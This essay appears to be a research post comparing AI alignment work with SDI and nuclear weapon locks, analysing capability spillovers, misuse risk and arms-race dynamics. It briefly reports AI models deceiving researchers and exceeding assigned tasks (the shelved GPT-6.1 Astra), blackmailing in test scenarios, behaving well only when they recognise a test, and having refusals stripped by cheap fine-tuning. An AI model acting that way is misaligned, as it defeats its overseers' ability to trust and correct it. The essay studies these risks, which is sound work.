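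| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training (three tests) | −43 to −28 percent |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | About −50 percent |
| Avoiding sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | −67 percent |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −88 to −81 percent |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people can't fully judge themselves. Scores on about half the safety tests correlated closely with capability. The result in the last row is true almost by definition, since a model with more general knowledge will usually have more knowledge about weapons.

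The result could depend on the choice of measure. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the square of the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy improves. Suppose model A is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B is right 95 percent of the time but reports 99 percent confidence, so its score is 0.04² + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Lower is better, so B gets a much better score even though A is better calibrated. Across real models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy.

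Ren and colleagues' results are better evidence about safety tests than about safety methods. A high correlation shows that more capable models do better on a safety test, but it doesn't show that training a model to be safer in that way makes it more capable. For example, teaching a model moral norms probably wouldn't improve its mathematics. To measure a capability externality, researchers would need to test a model's abilities before and after applying a safety method, as OpenAI did by giving exams to GPT-4 with and without RLHF.

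The models in *Safetywashing* are also old, and later studies disagree about how capability relates to safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relationship between capability and how readily models choose dangerous actions. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models were safer when planning long tasks on a computer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, mentions several with preliminary signs that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack.

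Small samples may explain some of this disagreement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on two safety tests and found an apparent trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The paper also found that more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, but this link faded with more models.

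Their results support Ren and colleagues' view that the choice of measure matters. In one test, models judged whether records of an AI agent's behavior were safe. The models' scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with their accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with their accuracy on the safe records alone.

### Capability work that helps alignment

In 2026, some alignment researchers argued that ordinary capability work now makes models better at alignment research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1. If models stay about as aligned as they are now, making them more capable should help people align their successors.

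Critics reply that many of the skills AI systems lack for alignment research, such as good judgment on questions without a checkable answer, are also skills they lack for AI research in general. Improving those skills would speed up both kinds of research and leave less time for slow work such as arranging a pause. The critics also doubt that skill is the main obstacle. A company that hands alignment research over to an AI has to trust it, and the tests of reward-seeking in o3 suggest that capability training can make a model less trustworthy.

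One answer is that AI companies already work so hard on training models to do AI research that outsiders can add very little. On this view, the greater danger comes from skills that companies aren't trying to train, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around an AI system. This is a reasonable defense of a small research group, but it is less reassuring about alignment teams inside the leading companies, because their work can go straight into the main models.

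If capability does help alignment this much, the developer with the most capable AI would also be best placed to make an alignment breakthrough. Protection and added power would then tend to arrive together, even if the alignment method added no capability. SDI had no equivalent, since building more offensive missiles did not help engineers build the shield.

### From most capability to least

Nobody seems to have applied all these methods to the same model and compared the results, so any ranking relies partly on judgment.

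| Method | Capability it probably adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness | A large gain in usefulness, little in knowledge | Strong, from tests with and without it |
| Scalable oversight | Possibly a lot, by making it possible to train models on work people can't grade | Weak, and mostly theoretical |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Some, through practice tasks, targets and better prompting | Good that such tasks can train models; weak that safety testing led to the training |
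| Interpretability | Occasional ideas for more efficient designs | Good for small models, from Poli and colleagues; weak for large ones |
| Data filtering and run-time controls | None, or a small loss | Good that they give control over information, from Ball and Hackemann; weak on capability |
| Robustness to jailbreaks | Little or none | Weak, and mostly theoretical |
| Verification | Almost none | Weak, and mostly theoretical |

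Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung rank robustness low because it makes a model's behavior more stable without changing the behavior itself, so it may have no direct path to misuse. They call the whole subject speculative. Robustness in a broader sense would rank higher. Ren and colleagues found that scores on an older test of deliberately confusing language questions had an 81.5 percent correlation with capability, and progress on such a test is hard to distinguish from general progress.

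Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing its developer used to train it. Bucknall and colleagues expect it to add little capability because it confirms facts about a system without changing it. A possible exception is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification and might reveal properties its developers didn't know about. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues considered formal verification methods severely underdeveloped and inadequate for language models.

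SDI's components varied in a similar way, from lasers that might have burned parked aircraft to small interceptors that couldn't reach the ground. But the alignment methods that add the least capability also do the least to give a system the goals its developer wants. Verification can show that a developer kept a promise, and robustness can keep good behavior stable, but another method has to produce that behavior first. An alignment breakthrough big enough to end a government's fear of losing control would probably need a training method, and training methods have added the most capability.

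The biggest gap in the evidence is about abilities that are dangerous in themselves. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) lists as an open question how much methods that stop models from inventing facts also improve the abilities a model would need to deceive its developers. Average exam scores like those OpenAI published for GPT-4 wouldn't show such an improvement.

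## Being a weapon compared with making a weapon usable

A rival might fear both SDI lasers and alignment methods, but for different reasons. An SDI laser would have harmed the Soviet Union by burning something. An alignment method can't attack anyone itself, and any harm from using one depends on what the model can do and what its owner asks for.

### Weapons, enablers and spin-offs

A weapon does harm directly, while an enabler makes a weapon or system usable, reliable or ready without doing harm itself. A spin-off is a separate technology that comes out of protective work but no longer depends on it.

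These cases differ in what would happen if the protective technology vanished. If an orbiting laser vanished, the threat of attack from it would vanish too. If an enabler vanished, its owner would still have the weapon but would be less able or less willing to use it. A spin-off would be unaffected. For example, Hyena, an efficient language-model design that drew on interpretability research, would run just as fast if everyone forgot that research.

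Some cases are harder to classify:

| Case | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SDI laser that can hit satellites | Weapon | It destroys the target itself |
| SDI tracking radar | Enabler | It can help aim an anti-satellite weapon but can't damage anything |
| SDI rocket rebuilt to drop a heavy re-entry vehicle | Spin-off | The builders would have to design and test a different vehicle |
| Missile shield that stops retaliation | Enabler | It makes a first strike with existing missiles less dangerous for the attacker |
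| Hacking tests reused as practice tasks | Spin-off | The tasks teach hacking whether or not anyone still uses them for safety |
| RLHF | Mostly an enabler | It mainly draws out ability that the model already has |

When Andropov attacked SDI in March 1983, he objected that it would make other weapons usable. Only the later complaint about space-strike weapons treated SDI as a weapon itself. Alignment is therefore much more like the shield Andropov described than like the lasers that worried Soviet generals.

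RLHF is the hardest case to classify because it changes the model itself, so the alignment can't be detached like a missile's radar. If an obedient model breaks into a power company's computers, the model is the weapon and its obedience is part of that weapon. GPT-4's exam results before and after training mostly support calling RLHF an enabler, although the distinction is less clear when training makes a very rare answer the usual one.

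The danger of an alignment technique depends on the system it makes usable. A method that should alarm nobody when applied to a spelling corrector should alarm many people when applied to a system that can plan a war. A powerful laser over Moscow, by contrast, would have been alarming whatever else the United States owned.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The permissive action link (PAL) is an enabler that resembles alignment even more than a missile shield does. It is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code.

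In the early 1960s the United States was placing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, and President Kennedy doubted that American control over them was strong enough to be legal. According to the National Security Archive, officials wanted locks to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, paused shipments to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

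The Joint Chiefs of Staff were unenthusiastic, arguing that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they thought readiness mattered more. The locks were originally called "prescribed action links", and "permissive" replaced "prescribed" partly because it might sound less restrictive to the military. On 6 June 1962, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon that NATO commands had or would receive, whether American or allied forces held it (The White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962).

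The Joint Chiefs were right that a lock makes any single weapon slower to fire, since a soldier has to wait for the code. But they missed that the locks gave Kennedy enough confidence to let the deployments go on. A locked bomb at a base in Europe is readier for war than an unlocked one that the president won't allow out of the United States, so in that sense the locks increased readiness as well as safety.

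The United States later shared the technology with the Soviet Union. RAND attributes this to self-interest, because Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons were less likely to go off by accident or on the orders of a rogue officer. Previous dealings between experts from the two countries also made cooperation easier.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to give Pakistan permissive action links (PALs) and decided against it, even though the United States had already helped France and Russia with sensitive points of nuclear security. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes the New York Times report on the decision. According to RAND, one American worry was that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk.

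Suppose a country keeps 10 weapons ready to fire, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of unauthorized use. The total risk is about 1 in 100 a year. Locks that cut the chance for each weapon to 1 in 5,000 would reduce the total to about 1 in 500. But if the locks made the government comfortable keeping 100 weapons ready, the total would be about 1 in 50, twice the original risk. That doesn't include the danger that a government with more weapons ready would use them deliberately in a crisis.

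Soviet commanders might also have kept more weapons ready if they trusted their locks, and RAND doesn't explain why this worry didn't stop the United States from helping them. American officials may have expected Moscow to keep a large force ready whatever the United States did, which would have left accidents as the only part of the danger they could influence.

### Whether the locks fit alignment better than SDI

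PALs are a closer analogy to alignment than SDI's lasers are. Neither a lock nor an alignment method harms anyone, but either can make an owner willing to field something that would otherwise stay in storage. RAND compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which let people drive faster. It expects more trustworthy and controllable AI to be used more in military and other critical roles. If the AI is Chinese, RAND sees three dangers for the United States: China would be a stronger competitor; its armed forces might adopt slightly safer but still unreliable systems, one of which might start a crisis; and a civilian accident might spread beyond China's borders.

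Alignment differs from a lock in important ways, though. RLHF made models much more useful to their customers, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful or more accurate. A lock also keeps the wrong people from using the bomb, while alignment guards against the behavior of the system itself. A nuclear bomb without a lock will still explode when its owner wants it to, but a misaligned AI may not do what its owner wants at all, so in this respect alignment is closer to the bomb's detonator than to its lock.

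The stakes differ even more. Fitting locks (PALs) to Soviet missiles didn't change who would win a nuclear war. SDI threatened to change that, and so would a superintelligence that one state could control. An American official could give the Soviet Union a lock without giving up anything important, but it's hard to imagine Washington or Beijing giving the other a method for making a superintelligence obey. Although PALs better illustrate how alignment adds to a state's power, SDI is the better guide to how much a rival might have to lose.

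Sharing would also be harder for technical reasons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that simple safety technologies were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical work and a lot of trust because each side risked exposing secrets. A state that accepted a lock from an adversary would also have to trust that the lock contained no hidden way to disable the weapon. Alignment methods are probably at the complex end, since explaining them means explaining a good deal about how to train a model. For this reason RAND prefers cooperation with China on matters such as risk management and accident reporting.

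RAND also considers the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway. It accepts that this is partly true but thinks even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. By that reasoning, an alignment method is worth guarding even when it adds no knowledge to a model.

### Why large-scale misuse may need alignment

Anyone who wants to use an AI system to dominate others needs the system to obey. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this creates a dilemma for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. An AGI whose goals differ from its designers' goals may take power for itself. But its designers couldn't use it to set up a dictatorship, because that requires carrying out long plans reliably, and a misaligned system would sooner or later depart from the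 plan. Aligning the system therefore makes a takeover by AI less likely but a takeover by its owners more likely.

This argument is strongest for ambitious misuse. Someone who only wants to cause destruction needs a much less obedient AI, and one accurate answer about how to make a pathogen might be enough. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge this and warn that partial alignment could be the worst of both worlds, good enough for a single catastrophic act but not good enough to prevent an AI takeover.

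They also deny that the dilemma follows from the meaning of alignment. An AI system is always aligned with somebody, and they call that group A. The people at risk of misuse are those outside A, whose interests the system ignores. If A included every being whose interests count morally, nobody would be left outside. They suggest two other ways to avoid the dilemma:

- **Limited goals.** A system that wants to "have fun tonight" has less reason to gather power than one that wants to maximize pleasure everywhere and forever.
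- **Habits instead of plans.** A system that responds to each situation with learned rules of thumb might be less drawn to seizing power, even if it were somewhat misaligned.

The type of alignment also matters. A system with static alignment shares its owner's goals as they are now, while one with dynamic alignment keeps up as those goals change. Static alignment is less useful for long campaigns of misuse, because the owner's goals will diverge from the system's. That divergence can also become misalignment, which brings back the danger of an AI takeover.

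These suggestions show that alignment doesn't have to make misuse easier, but rival governments would find them less reassuring. No defense ministry would pay for an AI that gave its enemies' interests equal weight, and a system that couldn't plan would be of little use for running a war or a research program. States would want alignment that is dynamic and loyal to them alone, which is the type that most increases the risk of misuse.

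Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a similar conclusion about current methods, because those methods can steer a model in almost any direction. How easily someone can misuse a method depends on their access to the model. Any user can try a jailbreak. Retraining with RLHF requires at least permission to fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Representation engineering, which inserts patterns into a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more or less honest, requires access to the model's inner workings. Designers can do all of these things, and so can a government that runs its own AI project or can give orders to a company that does.

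They think some influential alignment techniques, if successful, would probably increase the chance of catastrophic misuse, though they accept that this is speculative. They are more confident that social measures, such as slowing down races and requiring outside risk assessments, should reduce both dangers. But those measures depend on cooperation, which is missing between rival states.

### The dangerous valley

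A developer may use an imperfectly aligned system if it is aligned well enough to make the risk worthwhile. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls the resulting risk to society the dangerous valley problem. Even a selfish developer won't deploy a very badly aligned system, and deploying a very well aligned one is mostly safe for everyone. In between, the risk may be low enough for the developer to accept but too high for society, because the developer gets much of the benefit and bears only part of the harm.

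Suppose a developer would gain 10 from deploying a system and lose 50 in a catastrophe, while society as a whole would gain 20 and lose 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 10 − 15 = −5 | 20 − 300 = −280 | The developer holds back, so nobody gains or loses |
| 10 percent | 10 − 5 = +5 | 20 − 100 = −80 | The developer deploys, and society is worse off |
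| 1 percent | 10 − 0.5 = +9.5 | 20 − 10 = +10 | The developer deploys, and both are better off |

With these numbers, the valley runs from 20 percent down to 2 percent. Alignment research that cut the risk from 30 percent to 10 percent would leave society worse off, even though the system would be three times safer.

The valley is wider for a rival state, which would suffer in the catastrophe but probably wouldn't share the gain. Even a 1 percent risk would put it in danger for no benefit. So a rival might reasonably prefer no progress in alignment to a little progress. Sagdeyev took a similar view of a missile shield that let some missiles through.

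Guest and colleagues assume that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately. They note that a developer who misjudged it could enter the valley without knowing. Alignment work can contribute to that mistake by making a system look safer than it is. The problem also arises before deployment, because a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous during training.

### Bad principals

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work to someone else. Guest and colleagues say there is a bad principal problem when the person or organization that an AI system obeys wants to misuse it. Alignment then makes the system more useful to that principal and lowers the risk of an accident that might have deterred them. Their main example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance.

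The person misusing a model is not always its principal. When an ordinary user asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the principal is the company, and a model better aligned with the company is more likely to refuse. But a developer can also train a model to help whoever is asking. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to avoid harm, it trained an early version to be as helpful as possible. A tester posing as an anti-AI radical got that version to name leading figures in AI and suggest assassinating them. OpenAI never planned to release it.

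Guest and colleagues recommend licenses for developing powerful AI, limits on access to large computing clusters, better protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and criminal penalties for misuse. They are confident that, with measures like these, support for alignment can be very beneficial overall. But nearly all the measures need a government with authority over the developer, so they don't work when the principal is the government.

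In a rivalry, each side regards the other as a bad principal. The better an AI system obeyed, the more its safety for everyone else would depend on the people giving the orders. Even if American officials used an obedient superintelligence only in ways they considered defensive, Chinese officials would still see a system that did whatever the American government wanted. Soviet leaders had the same difficulty with Reagan's assurances about SDI.

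### Control and power

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, takes this reasoning further in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether people or machines wield it. In his view, an AI that could explain nature much better than any scientist would also reveal how to make terrible weapons, just as quantum mechanics led to both modern medicine and the atomic bomb. He accepts that alignment work reduces some risks, but argues that it brings that power closer by making superintelligence easier to sell.

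Nielsen calls alignment a form of "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it anyway. Safety that no company has a reason to supply, such as stopping the spread of dangerous technologies, gets much less attention. He expects militaries and intelligence agencies to develop their own, less restricted versions of commercial models, using the same techniques that made the commercial ones acceptable.

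Part of Nielsen's argument seems to conflict with the idea that alignment is an enabler. He says that unrestricted systems are much easier to build than aligned ones, because understanding reality is a clear goal while people disagree endlessly about what an AI should refuse to do. If so, it isn't obvious why anyone would need alignment to build a dangerous system. The conflict disappears if alignment has two parts: obedience, which makes a system useful and which every owner wants, and restrictions on what the system will do, which many owners would prefer to remove. Nielsen's point about instability applies to the restrictions, and his point about speeding up AI applies mainly to obedience.

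Others in AI safety apply the same reasoning to every technical advance in the field. They say that no advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it. An obedient AI can help its user build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding models help developers improve them faster, and a truthful AI will answer truthfully when someone asks how to build something reckless. This warning is useful, but it doesn't mean all advances are equally risky. A method for checking how much computing a rival has used would be hard for anyone to turn into a weapon.

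Nielsen's argument against doing alignment work is weaker than his argument that such work isn't enough. He admits he doesn't know what to do instead, and says controlling superintelligence may well be helpful and desirable. If companies are going to build superintelligence anyway, building it without alignment would add the danger of losing control to the dangers he describes. His argument would justify slowing down alignment work only if that also slowed down superintelligence by enough to matter.

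### Whether distrust keeps AI out of use

Alignment works as an enabler only if owners hold back systems they don't trust. OpenAI did this in September 2026. The company confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported.

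With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had a more capable model that it couldn't sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. But in internal tests it reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it. These faults matter more in a model that works alone, because nobody is watching each step.

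By mid-November OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world. If better alignment made the release possible, it turned a shelved capability into a product in under two months.

This is good evidence about a company but weaker evidence about a state. OpenAI had customers to lose and other models to sell them. It was also deciding only whether to release the model to the public, and a developer can keep using a model it doesn't release. A government that thought it was about to lose a war would weigh using an unreliable AI against being defeated, and might use it.

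Civilian analysts expect armed forces to hold back from using AI they distrust. RAND's prediction that more trustworthy AI would spread into military use implies that less trustworthy AI spreads more slowly, but RAND gives no example of an armed force rejecting a system out of distrust. Guest and colleagues suggest telling defense officials that AI systems are often unreliable in ways that are especially serious in war, in the hope of making them more reluctant to use AI. That advice makes sense only if officials listen to such warnings.

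Nielsen gives some reasons to doubt that they will. People already hand life-and-death decisions to guided missiles, which sometimes make fatal errors. The Soviet Union went much further with Dead Hand, a system that he says was designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were killed. The Soviet military presumably knew that Dead Hand could fail, but judged that losing the ability to retaliate would be worse.

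Engineers can test a guided missile hundreds of times and estimate how often it will miss. Testing gives no such estimate for a misaligned AI that behaves well because it recognizes the test, which should make a careful general trust the AI less. But Dead Hand suggests that fear can overcome this sort of caution. Distrust probably keeps AI out of military use fairly well in peacetime but rather badly in a crisis. If so, an alignment breakthrough would add most to a state's usable power in peacetime, because in a crisis the state might have used the system anyway.

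### A model that refuses orders

So far alignment has meant that a system does what its developer wants. A developer could want a system that refuses to start wars, even when its own government orders it to. Such a system would be aligned, and it would make its owner less dangerous.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 resisted giving answers considered harmful even when its own designers asked for them. They think a superhuman AI with the firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be better at spotting tricks than people would be at inventing them. They also suggest that AI able to pursue its own goals over long periods might be harder to misuse than a passive tool, which anyone can use once they get past its safeguards.

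There are several obstacles to making AI systems resist misuse. A developer might make a system controllable without making its resistance to misuse strong enough, which is the combination most useful to an attacker. Few customers want an assistant that argues with them, and Nielsen doubts that national militaries would accept a model with restrictions on what it will reveal. Some safety research also works against refusal. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them if their goals turn out to be wrong, but this also lets people redirect them.

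It is hard to build an AI system that its developers can correct but can't turn to attack. If the system won't let them change its goals, any mistake in those goals is permanent, which is the loss of control that alignment was supposed to prevent. If it does let them, it will refuse to attack only as long as they want it to. A government worried about losing control would have good reason to choose a system whose goals it can change, even if it had no plans to attack anyone.

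Refusals are also cheap to remove. Guest and colleagues cite research in which people with access to a language model's weights largely removed its safety features for a few hundred dollars, using ordinary computers. Future methods may make refusals more durable, but a developer with the weights, staff and computing needed to train the model would be best placed to undo them. Brilliant Pebbles could not have hit the ground even if Washington had ordered it, but a model's owner can remove its refusal to attack by retraining it.

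## Whether a rival can tell protective from offensive uses

How much a rival should fear a technology that can both protect and attack depends partly on whether the rival can tell which use the owner intends. From outside a data center, a rival government usually could not tell whether a model still refuses to attack or its owner has retrained it to comply. Soviet officials had a similar problem with SDI, because a laser built to destroy missiles might also damage things on the ground.

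### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this property distinguishability. Robert Jervis made it central to the theory of arms races in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the steps a country takes to protect itself make other countries less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

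| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell | Very dangerous, because even a peaceful country has to arm like an aggressor | Countries alarm each other, but each can still become fairly safe |
| Outsiders can tell | Aggression may pay, but others get some warning | Very safe |

When rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a country that only wants safety can arm itself without alarming its neighbors by buying weapons that clearly can't be used to invade. An aggressor has to buy offensive weapons, which reveals its intentions. Governments can also agree to ban weapons that are useful mainly for attack.

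Nuclear weapons complicate the distinction between protective and offensive uses. Jervis accepted that no defense against them was possible and that deterrence had taken its place. On that view, a submarine missile that can survive an attack and retaliate is defensive, while a shield over cities is threatening. Andropov knew that the shield would stop missiles, but he worried that its owner might fire first, and no inspection of the shield could have settled whether it would. Being able to tell protective from offensive uses matters more for the complaint about space-strike weapons, where the doubt was about the hardware's purpose.

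Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), studied arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look very closely to catch cheating. If the technology is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Arms control is hardest when both are true, because any inspection thorough enough to be useful is too intrusive to accept. The same trade-off should arise with protective and offensive uses, though Vaynman and Volpe were not writing about those.

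### Assurances about SDI

Gorbachev refused to judge SDI by what Americans said it was for. He wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that neither country would rely on assurances of good intentions when its security was at stake, and that a weapon is "evaluated by its capabilities".

Reagan and Gorbachev argued about this in Geneva in November 1985. According to the American record, *Geneva (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 5th Session* (1985), Gorbachev said that weapons built to stop missiles could also strike the Earth, and that the Soviet Union "could never know for sure" what they were for. Reagan offered to open American laboratories so that Soviet scientists could see for themselves. Gorbachev agreed to open laboratories only if both countries first banned the development of space weapons.

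Soviet visitors might have learned less than Reagan supposed. He conceded in the same conversation that SDI researchers were studying lasers and particle beams that could be used as weapons, though he said they were meant to stop missiles, not to kill people. A visitor who saw a laser would still have had to guess its purpose. Gorbachev also pointed out that researchers tend to find things they hadn't expected, so visitors in 1985 could have learned little about what a laboratory would produce ten years later.

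Then Gorbachev asked, with some emotion, why Reagan wouldn't believe him when he said the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan answered that nobody could ask Americans to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defense. Gorbachev had used the same argument against Reagan. Reagan also brought up the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which Americans suspected could help run a missile defense, so his government was also judging Soviet hardware by its capabilities.

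Eight days later, Reagan wrote to Gorbachev that he recognized such matters could not be taken on faith. He added that the United States had no intention of using SDI to gain an advantage, but Gorbachev could not verify that intention.

### Shultz's idea of a separate limit

Some of Reagan's advisers wanted to offer more than assurances. Nitze had told Shultz that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced" and thought the United States needed to address it. Shultz suggested negotiating limits on space-strike weapons while keeping SDI. The United States would have given up hardware that could attack the ground, which would have made the rest of the program more clearly defensive.

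The State Department had asked the National Academy of Sciences committee for technical advice. The committee's physicists saw no reason to pursue the distinction, since nuclear weapons would be far better for attacking the ground. They thought American negotiators could therefore credibly say that SDI had no offensive purpose, though they acknowledged that this raised a problem of intent and capability. Reagan made a similar argument at Reykjavik. According to the State Department's record of the meeting, he said that ballistic missiles were the quickest and surest way to hit targets on Earth.

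This was probably true of American plans, and Gorbachev could have heard much the same from his own side. His interpreter, Pavel Palazhchenko, recalled Velikhov saying at Reykjavik that hitting the ground with lasers would be extremely difficult and not worth the cost. But telling a rival that a weapon would be inefficient only helps if the rival expects you to care about efficiency in a crisis. Soviet generals worried that beams would strike without warning, which a laser might have done better than a missile.

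Shultz's limit would probably have worked for small interceptors. They couldn't survive the fall through the atmosphere, so a treaty could have allowed them and banned large lasers, whose mirrors would have been hard to hide in orbit. Lasers would have been harder to sort, because light from a deuterium-fluoride laser could reach the ground while light from a hydrogen-fluoride laser could not, yet the two might have looked much alike from a distance. To tell them apart, inspectors would have needed to examine the fuel and the optics, and would have learned a good deal about how the weapon worked.

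Even a perfect limit of this kind would have met only one of the three main Soviet demands. It would still have allowed SDI to attack satellites and stop Soviet missiles, and Moscow probably feared the missile defense most.

The two governments could also have agreed that any beam able to burn or disable a whole city counted as a weapon of mass destruction, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans from orbit. Before SDI, Soviet officials had suggested that the ban might cover particle beams. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that it wouldn't cover most of them, because they hit single points. At Reykjavik, Reagan mentioned the ban and offered to work on any further Soviet concerns about attacks from space, but Gorbachev didn't accept the offer in that conversation.

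### Drawing the line at the laboratory

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev wanted to restrict where the Americans tested SDI, whatever its purpose. This made some sense, because Moscow would not have to guess what space-based components were for if the Americans kept them in the laboratory. American officials had argued that nobody could verify a ban on research, but a test in orbit is fairly easy to see.

Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, argues in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that Reagan should have agreed to limit the program to the laboratory. He believed it had enough unsolved problems to keep its researchers busy there for years. He also thought there was "plenty of wiggle room" in the word "laboratory", which made the limit easier for the Americans to work under but would have made violations harder to prove.

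Soviet leaders also seem to have had trouble telling how far SDI had progressed. Yonas quotes material prepared for Gorbachev that put the Soviet Union four to five years behind in research on space-based missile defense. It also said Americans believed a layered defense should let through no more than 0.1 percent of attacking missiles. In 2014, Shultz told Yonas that Gorbachev had been convinced the United States already had a successful SDI technology, but Yonas, who ran much of the science, thought the program had few accomplishments of any kind.

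This is a participant's account, written decades later, and it is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's statement at Reykjavik that SDI was not of military concern. Yonas also suspects, without much evidence, that American disinformation contributed to the bad advice. Still, physicists and members of Congress were publicly debating SDI at the time, and Soviet experts had written skeptical reports on it. If Gorbachev could still be so wrong about what existed, he was unlikely to be able to judge its purpose.

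### Reagan's offer to share

Reagan offered a more radical answer at Geneva, where he said that whichever country developed a workable defense would share it. Gorbachev questioned his sincerity because the United States didn't share its most advanced technology even with its allies.

At Reykjavik, Reagan made the offer more definite. He proposed a treaty that would immediately commit the United States to share the benefits of strategic defense, together with the elimination of ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said he could not take this seriously, because the Americans would not let the Soviet Union have oil drilling equipment or "even milk factories", and sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought the benefits would not be shared. Gorbachev said he didn't think Reagan knew what the project contained.

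The proposal was better than Gorbachev admitted, because if neither side had ballistic missiles, a shield against them could no longer support a first strike with them. But Reagan was promising to hand over something that didn't exist, and he had little more than two years left in office. A later president could have refused to hand it over after the Soviet Union had given up its missiles.

The promise to share SDI technology was even harder to believe because the hardware could also be used to attack. A shared laser would have given Moscow a weapon for destroying American satellites, and perhaps for blinding American soldiers. The more dangerous the technology looked to Soviet officials, the less reason they had to think the Pentagon would ever share it.

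### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Outsiders can observe even less of an AI project than they could of SDI. A large mirror in orbit is visible, and there are few ordinary reasons to launch one.

| What a rival might examine | What it could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and chip purchases | Roughly how much computing the other side has | Whether the computing goes to alignment, capability or ordinary customers |
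| A published training method | How it works and what it might add | What behavior the developer rewards with it |
| A released model | How it behaves in tests | How it would behave after retraining |
| An unreleased model | Very little without spying | Almost everything |

A rival can't tell whether a model's training is protective or offensive just from knowing that the developer uses RLHF. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and could train a model on either with the same procedure. A developer could substitute comparisons that rewarded good military planning without changing the algorithm, and a rival couldn't detect the switch from the data center's electricity use. The rival would need to see the data and the reward, which are among the things that companies are least willing to reveal.

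The 2025 AI Frontiers article on observability covers a related difficulty, telling how advanced a rival's project is. Governments can watch computing power, chips and data centers, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and better use of data, which are much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

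A government could see a threat that isn't there or miss a real one. In one of the article's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a race for superintelligence, when China is only building a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design and the government responds too late. The article warns that this uncertainty could push each side to attack first, for fear that the other is about to.

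An alignment breakthrough would probably be hard for a rival to detect. It might consist of some mathematics and a change to the training code, with no new building for a satellite to photograph. The rival might not learn of it for months, or might suspect a breakthrough that had not happened, as Gorbachev apparently did with SDI.

Spying could give a rival some of the information it lacks. AI Frontiers describes security at Western laboratories as shockingly lax, and notes that Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which makes them easier to study. It adds that the spying needed to monitor a project is hard to separate from stealing its secrets. For alignment the two are almost the same, because a spy who has learned enough to judge whether a new method works has probably learned the method.

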